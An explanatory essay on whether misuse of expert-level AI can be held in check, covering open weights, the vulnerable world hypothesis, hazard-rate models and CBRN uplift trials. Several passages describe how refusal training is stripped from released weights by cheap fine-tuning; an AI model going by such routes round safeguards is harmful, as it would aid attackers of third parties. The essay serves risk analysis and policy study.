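# Whether misuse of AI can be held in check once it reaches AGI level

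## Expert-level AI, misuse and what stability means

Misuse of AI means people deliberately using AI systems to cause serious harm. It already happens, mostly in fraud and computer intrusion. The larger worry is that a system able to do a trained specialist's work would give the skills of a virologist or a professional hacker to anyone able to use it, and a very small number of those people would want to kill on a large scale. How companies release AI and how closely states watch the people who use it depend partly on whether governments and AI companies could keep preventing such attacks once these skills are easy to obtain.

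AI at this level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has shifted since only technical papers used it. For questions about misuse, it can be taken to mean AI that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled human experts. By late 2026 AI had passed that level in some kinds of work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. AI lagged in work that depends on judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful,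 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters disagree about how far AI still has to go. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI systems to outclass the best human research teams during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark extrapolations overstate by about 33-fold the length of the tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI.

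AI can be misused before it has the full set of skills. An attacker needs competence in only one or two fields, so a system that is expert in virology but very poor at choosing research directions could matter more for misuse than a better-rounded one.

### Why expertise is scarce, and what software changes

Human specialists in dangerous fields spend years at university and more years in supervised work. Much of the know-how passes from person to person, and each teacher can take on only a few trainees at a time. This training also gives some unplanned protection against misuse, because supervisors and colleagues see what a trainee is working on, ask what it is for, and sometimes notice when the answer is odd. Someone who trained in order to do harm would have to hide that purpose for years, while building a career that gave them a reason not to go through with it.

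Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and that the same person seldom has both. He suggests the two may even be negatively correlated, since someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. One exception he names is Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs for nearly 20 years while evading the FBI. Another is Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. A third is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

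These cases support the argument only up to a point. Ivins worked inside the profession, so colleagues do not reliably stop dangerous insiders. There have also been too few attacks to show how much of the world's safety has come from a shortage of skill and how much from a shortage of people who want to start an epidemic. Amodei calls the gap between what AI makes possible and what violent people choose to do the best objection to his own worry. He answers that motives change unpredictably, and that a rare motive has to turn up only once.

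AI expertise avoids most of the limits on human expertise. The developer pays for training once and can then copy the system. Training *N* human specialists costs *N* × *H*, where *H* is the cost of training one. Training an AI system and running *N* instances costs *F* + *N* × *c*, where *F* is the cost of training and *c* is the cost of running one instance, so the average cost per instance falls towards *c* as *N* grows. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful system could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. (His "powerful AI" is more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined above, but the same cost formula applies.) The shortage of teachers also stops being a limit, because the user does not have to learn the trade.

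When an expert-level AI replaces a human colleague who might have noticed misuse, that check is lost unless someone builds a substitute. A company that runs the system on its own computers can train it to refuse certain requests and can look for suspicious patterns of use. Unlike the colleague's oversight, which was unplanned and free, these safeguards have to be set up deliberately, and the company can stop paying for them.

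An attacker using expert-level software would still need a laboratory, materials and someone to do the physical work, and much practical knowledge is hard to write down. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described six months of work with specialists on biological attacks. Some of the steps an attacker would need were easy to find with a search engine. Others were "missing", either scattered across textbooks or known only to people with the experience to tell what has gone wrong when a procedure fails. The models of 2023 could sometimes supply the missing steps, but mostly could not. By 2026 Amodei's concern had shifted to a model that guides a person of ordinary ability through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. Such a model would make tacit knowledge less of an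 advantage, but an attacker would still need materials and patience.

### Weights, hosting and cost

Who can use such a system, and who can stop them, depends on where it runs. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and the full set of weights is, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

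The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network vast quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

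Fine-tuning is further training, done after pre-training, on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and it costs far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning one of its models with the outputs of a stronger one, though it did not report what the pre-training had cost. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model good at particular tasks and to teach it to refuse harmful ones. As Amodei told Patel, fine-tuning does not remove the worrying knowledge and abilities; the model just learns not to output them. Somebody who holds the weights can therefore fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

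Running a finished model, which is called inference, takes more computing power for newer models than for older ones because newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Even so, a single task costs very little compared with training. This matters for control because the cost of training limits how many organisations can create a leading model, but very many people could afford to use one if they had access.

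Developers grant access in two main ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and its weights stay there while users send requests and receive answers. The provider can filter requests, keep records, close accounts, and correct a fault for all users at once. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but on the provider's machines and terms. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and after that the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a safer version. Websites that distribute models can remove one, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers but a weak one to determined ones.

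Developers keep releasing models openly because doing so has benefits. Researchers can study and adapt a system they could not afford to train, for instance to serve a language that large companies neglect. Hospitals or law firms can run it on their own machines without sending private records to a third party. Outsiders can search it for flaws. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only months, so both these benefits and the loss of control over how the models are used arrive soon after each advance.

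Theft of a hosted model's weights has much the same effect as open release, except that nobody gets the chance to hold the model back or make it safer first. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

### Misuse and loss of control

AI could also do great harm without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from "loss of control", which they define as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Amodei's essay illustrates the distinction by imagining a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate. One worry is what the country itself wants. If its people instead have no aims of their own and work as mercenaries for whoever hires them, that worry goes away, but a terrorist could hire them.

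The two problems need different remedies, and in one respect those remedies conflict. A model that did exactly what its user asked would be a success at control, but it would also be an ideal tool for misuse. To prevent misuse, a developer has to build a model that disobeys some of its users.

In the 2023 interview, Patel raised an objection to worrying about misuse. If bad people can direct a powerful AI system to bad ends, then somebody has worked out how to direct one, which was supposed to be the hard part. Amodei agreed that this makes misuse a problem for the optimistic scenario, but he thought it should be planned for anyway. "We should be planning for success not for failure," he said. He argued that any plan that ends well must solve misuse as well as misalignment (the failure of an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended), however hard misalignment proves to be. He added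 that the stakes are comparable, because if a model could take over the world on its own, a small group in control of it could use it to do the same.

The argument shows that both problems must be solved, but not how to divide effort between them. Someone who thinks loss of control is nearly certain will still want most of the effort to go toward preventing it. The argument also applies to misuse other than terrorism. Amodei's 2026 essay treats the use of AI by governments or companies to seize power as a separate form of misuse, which he thinks probably deserves more worry than destruction by small groups. This complicates prevention, because keeping powerful AI in few hands makes misuse by small groups harder but may help whoever controls the AI to seize power.

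### Stable and unstable equilibrium

An equilibrium is a state that does not change unless something disturbs it. What happens after a disturbance depends on the kind of equilibrium. Take a light rod one metre long with a weight at one end. Hang it from a pivot with the weight at the bottom, and a push sets it swinging until friction brings it back to rest. This is a stable equilibrium, and nobody has to watch it. Now turn the rod over and balance it on its pivot with the weight at the top. In principle it can stand there for ever. In practice it always leans a little, and the further it leans the harder gravity pulls it over. For small angles, a rod released at a tilt of θ₀ has after *t* seconds a tilt of

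θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*/τ), where τ = √(*L*/*g*).

Here *L* is the length of the rod, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. For a one-metre rod τ is about 0.32 seconds, so a tilt of a tenth of a degree grows to one degree in just under a second and to ten degrees about 0.7 seconds later. Because small tilts grow like this, the upright position is an unstable equilibrium.

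A person can still keep the rod upright by hand. Each correction takes almost no force if it comes early, but the corrections can never stop, and a second or two of inattention lets the rod fall, however careful the person has been until then. Another way is to hold the rod steady while someone else fits a bracket at the base. This takes considerable effort for a while, but the person can let go once the bracket is in place.

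For AI, the disturbance might be the theft of a model's weights, or a developer dropping its safeguards to save money. Whether it would grow is an empirical question that we cannot answer by analogy. It might grow if copies of the weights spread until they could not be recovered, and if one company dropping its safeguards gave its rivals a reason to do the same. It might also die out if the dangerous ability turned out to be of little use without scarce materials, or if defences had improved by the time it spread.

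The first question is whether a world in which a great many people can use expert-level AI can stay safe. No world avoids all crime, so "safe" here means avoiding attacks that kill millions. The second question is whether such safety would need permanent effort, or effort only until something else can maintain it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known general case for pessimism. Better defence is the most obvious candidate for making safety last without permanent effort. Amodei sees some hope that defenders in computer security could keep up with attackers or overtake them. He expects less in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment have to be organised across whole populations.

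John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who then led the team that fine-tunes its models, faced the second question in a 2024 conversation with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Patel asked what the plan would be if AGI arrived the following year. Schulman did not expect that, but thought two or three years possible. If it came much sooner than expected, he said, OpenAI might hold off training a more capable model and limit the scale of its release of the one it had. Patel pointed out that other companies would soon reach the same level, and asked what everyone would then be waiting for. Schulman said the large developers would need to agree on limits to training and deployment, since otherwise each would be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead. When Patel pressed him again on what the pause would be for, he said he had no good answer.

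He did think that an agreement was possible, because only a few organisations can muster the capital and the many complicated parts needed to train the largest models. But he was "not sure how you would maintain this equilibrium for a long period of time". By equilibrium he meant the agreement among developers, which is narrower than the safety of the world. It is still unstable in the same way as the balanced rod, because one developer's departure gives the others a reason to leave. The agreement also depends on training staying expensive, and Bengio and colleagues report that cheaper methods, such as training a model on a stronger one's outputs, already let less wealthy developers build powerful systems.

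Schulman preferred a series of small releases to a long lockdown. Each would be a little more capable than the last and safer by at least as much, and developers could slow down if something looked frightening. He said that holding everything back and then releasing it would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". In the good outcome he described, developers solve the technical problems and then release very capable AI systems that carry out people's wishes but resist catastrophic misuse. He also wanted monitoring of the released systems to catch whatever the tests had missed. A pause among developers would end once the systems were released, but monitoring would have to continue for as long as people used them.

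## The argument that the situation after AGI is unstable

The monitoring that Schulman wanted would have no end date. Some people think this is true of prevention in general once expert-level AI exists. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A deep understanding of how the world works is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge people need to cure and build also helps them to kill and destroy.
2. Expert-level AI makes this knowledge cheap to apply, because its users can skip the years of training.
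3. Among billions of people, a few want to kill on a large scale.
4. Once copies of a capable AI system have spread, nobody can recall them.
5. Therefore the world stays safe only while somebody keeps stopping those few people, and that work can never end.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Someone could accept the first four statements and still expect attacks to fail, because attackers need scarce materials or because the same AI helps defenders more. The argument also needs the premise that technology offers a small group some way of killing millions that ordinary defences would not stop.

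### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of that claim is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one. More exactly, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

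Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic default condition, which is more or less the world as it is now, by three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to make it almost impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. Second, there is no reliable way to get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are involved. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many follow self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

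Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, since he could not persuade colleagues to stay silent without telling them why, and others would have discovered it anyway. No government could have collected all the glass and metal. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed, some by people who just wanted to see what would happen.

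He sorts vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | A few powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | An arms race in which whoever strikes first survives |
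| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who go ahead in good faith are unlucky | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Terrorism with the help of expert-level AI would be a Type-1 problem. The more harm an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still be a Type-1 problem. Bostrom imagines a bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would survive if this were possible. If the same five people could spend the year making a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. So the argument would hold even if AI only brought one very destructive act within reach of a small, determined team.

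Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed. A vulnerability can close when someone invents an affordable protection. Until then, Bostrom argues, the world can leave the default condition by adopting far more intensive policing and stronger global governance.

### Recipes for ruin

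Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, defines a "recipe for ruin" in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) as a simple and inexpensive recipe that people with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. This is narrower than Bostrom's idea of a black ball, which could be expensive and difficult to use. Whether something counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a working shield is invented first. But Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. The only protection from those would be to hold back the science that leads to them.

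In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) connects this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thinks the basic danger is the power such a system confers, whether a person or the system itself uses it. ASI might quickly find recipes that people would otherwise have discovered centuries later or never. This part of his argument is weaker for AGI, because a system about as capable as a skilled expert would mostly help attackers do what some experts already know how to do, at least until many copies of it begin to speed up research.

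Nielsen bases the dual-use premise on history. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the harms. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that they cannot be separated. Nielsen concedes that whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm overall is an empirical question.

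His most distinctive claim is that unrestricted systems are easier to build than guarded ones. He argues that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal because answers can be checked against reality. A guarded system needs that understanding plus restrictions that people have to agree on and keep revising. So anyone who can build a guarded system can more easily build an unrestricted one, and some will want to. Armed forces, many open-source developers and people who object to such limits on principle are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous truths. He concludes that alignment is "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation". As evidence he cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to make an openly released language model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

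*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares guarded AI to safe matches. Societies prevent fires by changing building materials, installing detectors and enforcing fire codes, rather than by making matches that cannot burn houses down. These measures cost far more and take far longer than improving a match.

Nielsen is right that building AI without restrictions costs less than building it with them, but this shows less than Nielsen concludes. Locks add to the cost of a building, yet most buildings have them. A developer who wants no restrictions still has to pay for pre-training, which costs far more than adding restrictions. The difference in cost matters most once someone else has paid for pre-training and the weights are in circulation.

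Nielsen also describes a commercial pressure toward safety. Companies train models to behave acceptably because customers, governments and the press punish them if they don't, and he thinks such training played a crucial part in ChatGPT's success. He calls this "market-supplied safety" and thinks it works where harm falls quickly and visibly on the customer, as in aviation. It works badly where harm falls on third parties or takes years to show. The victims of a terrorist attack would be third parties, so a company has a weaker commercial reason to make its model useless to terrorists than to make it polite.

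### How the risk adds up

A simple model shows what "lasting prevention" would have to achieve. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophic attack given that none has yet happened. Then

*h* = *A* × *c* × *m* × *d*

where *A* is the number of serious attempts per year, *c* is the share of attackers who obtain the AI capability, *m* is the share who obtain the materials or access they need, and *d* is the share who get past the defences. (Strictly, the product is the expected number of successful attacks per year, which is almost the same thing when it is small.) The chance of getting through the first *t* years is

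*S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*)),

where *H*(*t*) is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over all those years.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the model behaves. Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year. One attacker in ten gets the AI, 5% get the materials, and 10% get past the defences. The hazard is 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year, and the chance of surviving a century is 61%. Now suppose the AI's weights leak and every attacker can use them, so that *c* is 1. The hazard rises to 5% a year and the chance of surviving a century falls below 1%, even though the number of attempts and the other barriers are unchanged.

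Suppose next that the hazard starts at 5% but halves every ten years, perhaps because defences keep improving. The cumulative hazard then never exceeds 0.72, and the chance of surviving forever is about 49%. If the hazard instead falls more slowly, to half its starting value after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty and so on, it still approaches zero, but the cumulative hazard grows without limit.

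| Hazard per year | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, constant | 61% | under 1% | 0 |
| 5%, constant | under 1% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 5%, falling to a half, a third, a quarter… every ten years | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 5%, halving every ten years | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The low constant hazard does better than the halving one for the first century and much worse after that. Lasting safety therefore requires a hazard that falls fast enough, because one that is merely low only postpones the catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite. The speed of the decline matters as much as the starting level. If the 5% hazard halved every five years, the chance of surviving forever would be 70%, and if it halved every twenty years,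 24%.

The formula is exact if each share counts only attackers who got through the previous stage, so that *m* is the share of those with the AI who also get the materials. But changing one factor while holding the others fixed, as the example did with the leak, is misleading. An attacker who can get hold of a restricted system is probably more capable than the nine who cannot, and so better at getting materials too. If those nine, once they have the AI, get materials 1% of the time instead of 5%, the leak raises the hazard to 1.4% a year instead of 5%, and the chance of surviving a century is 25%.

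Other connections increase the risk. A system that helps plan an attack might also help the attacker find materials and avoid notice, which raises *m* and *d*. The number of attempts may rise once people believe an attack can succeed, and Bostrom expects a first attack to give more people the idea. Defenders can use AI as well, which lowers *d*, so the net effect of a leak depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of AI.

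Uncertainty about the size of the hazard also limits how much a modest reduction helps. In the formula, halving the number of attempts halves the hazard. Yet Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk from Type-1 technologies, because nobody knows within several powers of ten how destructive such a technology would be. The model gives a similar result if the cumulative hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1,000. The chance of catastrophe is then about 65%, and halving the hazard lowers it only to 59%. A modest reduction in any one factor helps most when the cumulative hazard is near 1, because catastrophe remains almost certain at much higher values and was already unlikely at much lower ones.

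### Testing the premises

As Nielsen (2023) acknowledges in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Many people also have a strong intuition that immense destruction cannot be cheap. Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to encounter a technology that makes its end near-inevitable.

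He replies that ignorance may be the only obstacle. He describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nothing burns there in ordinary conditions, so its inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide fire absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, any of them could start one. Ruin could be just as easy on Earth even though it has never happened by accident, because accidents have tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and a person who understands the subject does not search at random.

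These arguments show that recipes for ruin are possible, but not that any exist. Nielsen admits that his belief in them rests largely on intuitions that vary with people's training. If there is an even chance that no such recipe exists, the long-run chance of escaping this particular danger is at least 50%, however badly governments behave.

Nielsen's closest real example of a recipe for ruin is fire, since one person can start a blaze at no cost and do billions of dollars of damage. He cites estimates that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and lost $55 billion to it, together about 1.9% of GDP. The example supports his claim that attack can be far cheaper than defence. It also shows that a society can live indefinitely with a cheap means of destruction, at a cost it hardly notices, when most of the protection is built into its buildings.

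Vulnerability is also a matter of degree. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is rather than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. If he is right, the arrival of AGI does not mark a sharp boundary between safety and ruin. A leaked model that adds little to what attackers can already do would barely increase the hazard, so the claim that one leak ends safety for good cannot be true of every leak. But people may get no clear signal when the hazard has become intolerable.

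Institutions have coped with dangerous technology before. Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons seventy-three years after Hiroshima, and no terrorist group is thought to have ever had one. The Montreal Protocol curbed the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. More recently, biologists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, publicly gave up the work after some scientists warned that it might lead to mass extinctions.

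Nielsen expects this habit of dealing with problems as they arise to keep working in the short term. He doubts it will stay fast enough, because society-wide defences develop only as quickly as institutions change, while ASI might uncover threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Bostrom adds that the warning could be as short as hours or days, and that even decades of warning about nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. As a counterpoint, Nielsen imagines telling someone in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. Ruin would have seemed inevitable. People instead developed the rule of law and democracy, though they had about seven thousand years to do it.

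The nuclear record fits the model well. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, remarked in a book published in 1974 that there was a very simple way to make a bomb. According to Nielsen, this prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen attributes this to the shortage of fissile material. The knowledge had spread and could not be recalled, but the materials remained out of reach, which is good evidence that irreversible spread need not be fatal. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that use common materials, or about computer attacks, which may need none.

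Amodei's remaining point is that people who want mass death are rarely able to cause it. Nielsen gives more detail on one of Amodei's exceptions, the cult Aum Shinrikyo. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. It ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought an Australian sheep station to prospect for uranium. One historian estimates that police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks nevertheless had limited success. A sceptic could say that even an organised, well-funded group failed, but Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence it lacked.

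Past attacks are weak evidence of how many people would attempt one if success were easy, because there have been few of them and people seldom attempt what they believe to be impossible. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred. That is at least 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and if each tried once in fifty years, there would be 160 attempts a year, compared with ten in the example. But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and a far smaller one would fit the historical record just as well.

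### Whether the danger passes

Lasting safety requires the hazard to fall, so much depends on whether there is any reason to expect that it will. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of technological civilisations passing through a "time of perils" that some survive and others do not. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk will stay high for some centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

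Thorstad starts with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of ending in extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, whatever *r* is. Even abolishing this century's risk would gain just one century's worth of value, because the survivors would face the same odds in the next. Protection today has the enormous value that many people claim for it only if the risk later falls and stays low, and Thorstad argues that the evidence for this hypothesis is poor. He concedes, in an online reply to a reader, that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of it is true would restore the enormous value.

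His argument concerns the moral importance of reducing existential risk, but the reasoning is also relevant to misuse. If expert-level AI creates a high hazard that lasts forever, ten years of perfect protection prevents harm only during those ten years. That may well be worthwhile for the people alive then. But anyone who defends burdensome restrictions as a way to secure the long-term future has to explain what will reduce the hazard while the restrictions are in place.

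Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one explanation, which is that safety is a luxury. When people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them and they accept risky technologies. As they grow richer, each extra purchase matters less and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, in what the two economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their model

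hazard = *k* × *T*^α × *x*^β

where *T* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people do not give up for safety, and *k*, α and β are constants. Everything depends on β being larger than α. If it is, a society that holds its consumption steady and spends every gain in wealth on safety can drive the hazard down. If it is not, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to nothing. A dominant recipe for ruin would be a case where no amount of spending works. Survival also requires the value of extra consumption to fade quickly enough as people get richer, and the authors cite several estimates that it does.

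With parameters chosen for illustration and a hazard today of about 0.1% a year, the hazard starts falling in roughly 25 years and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. By the paper's formula, the hazard eventually declines at about 0.4% a year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. If the hazard instead started at 5% and fell no faster, the chance of survival would be about four in a million. If AI makes misuse as dangerous as the more alarming versions of the argument suggest, growing richer will not reduce the danger in time, and something else will have to do so within years or decades.

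In the same model, freezing technology at a level where the hazard is above zero makes catastrophe inevitable, because the danger remains and the protections never arrive. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This conclusion concerns technology in general, including defences, so it is not a case for racing ahead with AI. The 2024 version has an example in which protections improve on their own fixed schedule and speeding up the dangerous technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. The 2025 conclusion also does not cover dangers that come from the act of developing something new, for which standing still is safest.

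The fall in the hazard also depends on policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs safety against consumption for everyone, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard from falling. AI has no single planner, since several companies and states each make their own decisions.

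### Whether "unstable equilibrium" is the right description

People who call the situation unstable may mean that capabilities spread irreversibly, that the hazard persists, or that each developer has a reason to break whatever limits the others observe. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies.

When a capability spreads irreversibly, the share of attackers who can get it rises and does not come down. This is serious, but it differs from the balanced rod of the previous section, which falls faster the further it leans. A leak might raise the hazard from 0.5% to 5% and leave it there, or defences might then bring it down. The spread also stops once everyone who wants the capability has it.

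A persistent hazard can lead to catastrophe even if the restrictions never leak. In the first version of the example, the restrictions permanently shut out nine in ten attackers, and catastrophe still arrives after 200 years on average. This situation is better described as metastable than unstable. In physics, a ball resting in a shallow dip on a shaking table is metastable because it rolls back after small knocks, but eventually a large one tips it out. Deepening the dip makes the ball safer. Better defences and tighter control of materials would do the same for misuse, and much of that protection could last even after the people who put it in place stop paying attention.

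The incentive to defect most resembles the balanced rod, because one departure from an agreement like the one Schulman hoped for encourages the next. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading AI developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who will take greater risks. Enforcement could change that incentive if the other parties could detect a departure and make it unprofitable.

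A dangerous model can be released even when nobody gains from it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the dangers decides for everyone. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of concluding that openly releasing a dangerous model would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one of them released it would be about 64%.

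"Unstable equilibrium" is therefore a good description of an agreement among developers to hold back. The safety of the world as a whole is closer to metastable, meaning that it can survive small shocks but not large ones. If a developer breaks the agreement by releasing its model's weights, a smaller shock could end that safety, and nobody can undo the release. Whether the release itself would end safety for good depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do and how quickly defenders can compensate.

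## How much AI adds to an attacker's abilities

A leaked model endangers people only to the extent that it improves on what attackers already have. Researchers call this improvement uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with only ordinary resources such as search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. They usually report it as a ratio, dividing the share of people who succeed when they also have AI by the share who succeed with ordinary resources alone. The initial chance of success matters as much as the ratio. A tenfold uplift changes little if the chance rises from one in ten million to one in a million, but a great deal if it rises from 1% to 10%.

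### How researchers measure uplift

The most direct method is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how they do. Only this method measures uplift itself. But it is slow, and the models are usually obsolete by the time the results come out. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the task has to be a harmless substitute or stop at a written plan.

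*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), describes a large trial in which people wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, mostly recruited people with a little relevant education, such as one college course in biology but no degree. One group used a search engine, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, so the researchers could separate the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated the instructions in some of the plans written with AI as highly as an expert teacher's. Yet the researchers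 confirmed a meaningful improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. An expert-sounding answer is therefore poor evidence that AI adds to an attacker's abilities, because people with a search engine may do nearly as well.

Small trials can instead miss real effects. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without the AI models available in summer 2023. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups, but with only 15 teams it could have missed a substantial one.

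Written tests are much cheaper. Specialists write difficult questions, other specialists answer them to set a standard, and a developer can then test each new model as soon as it is built. A good score shows that the model can answer hard questions, but not whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to use a right one.

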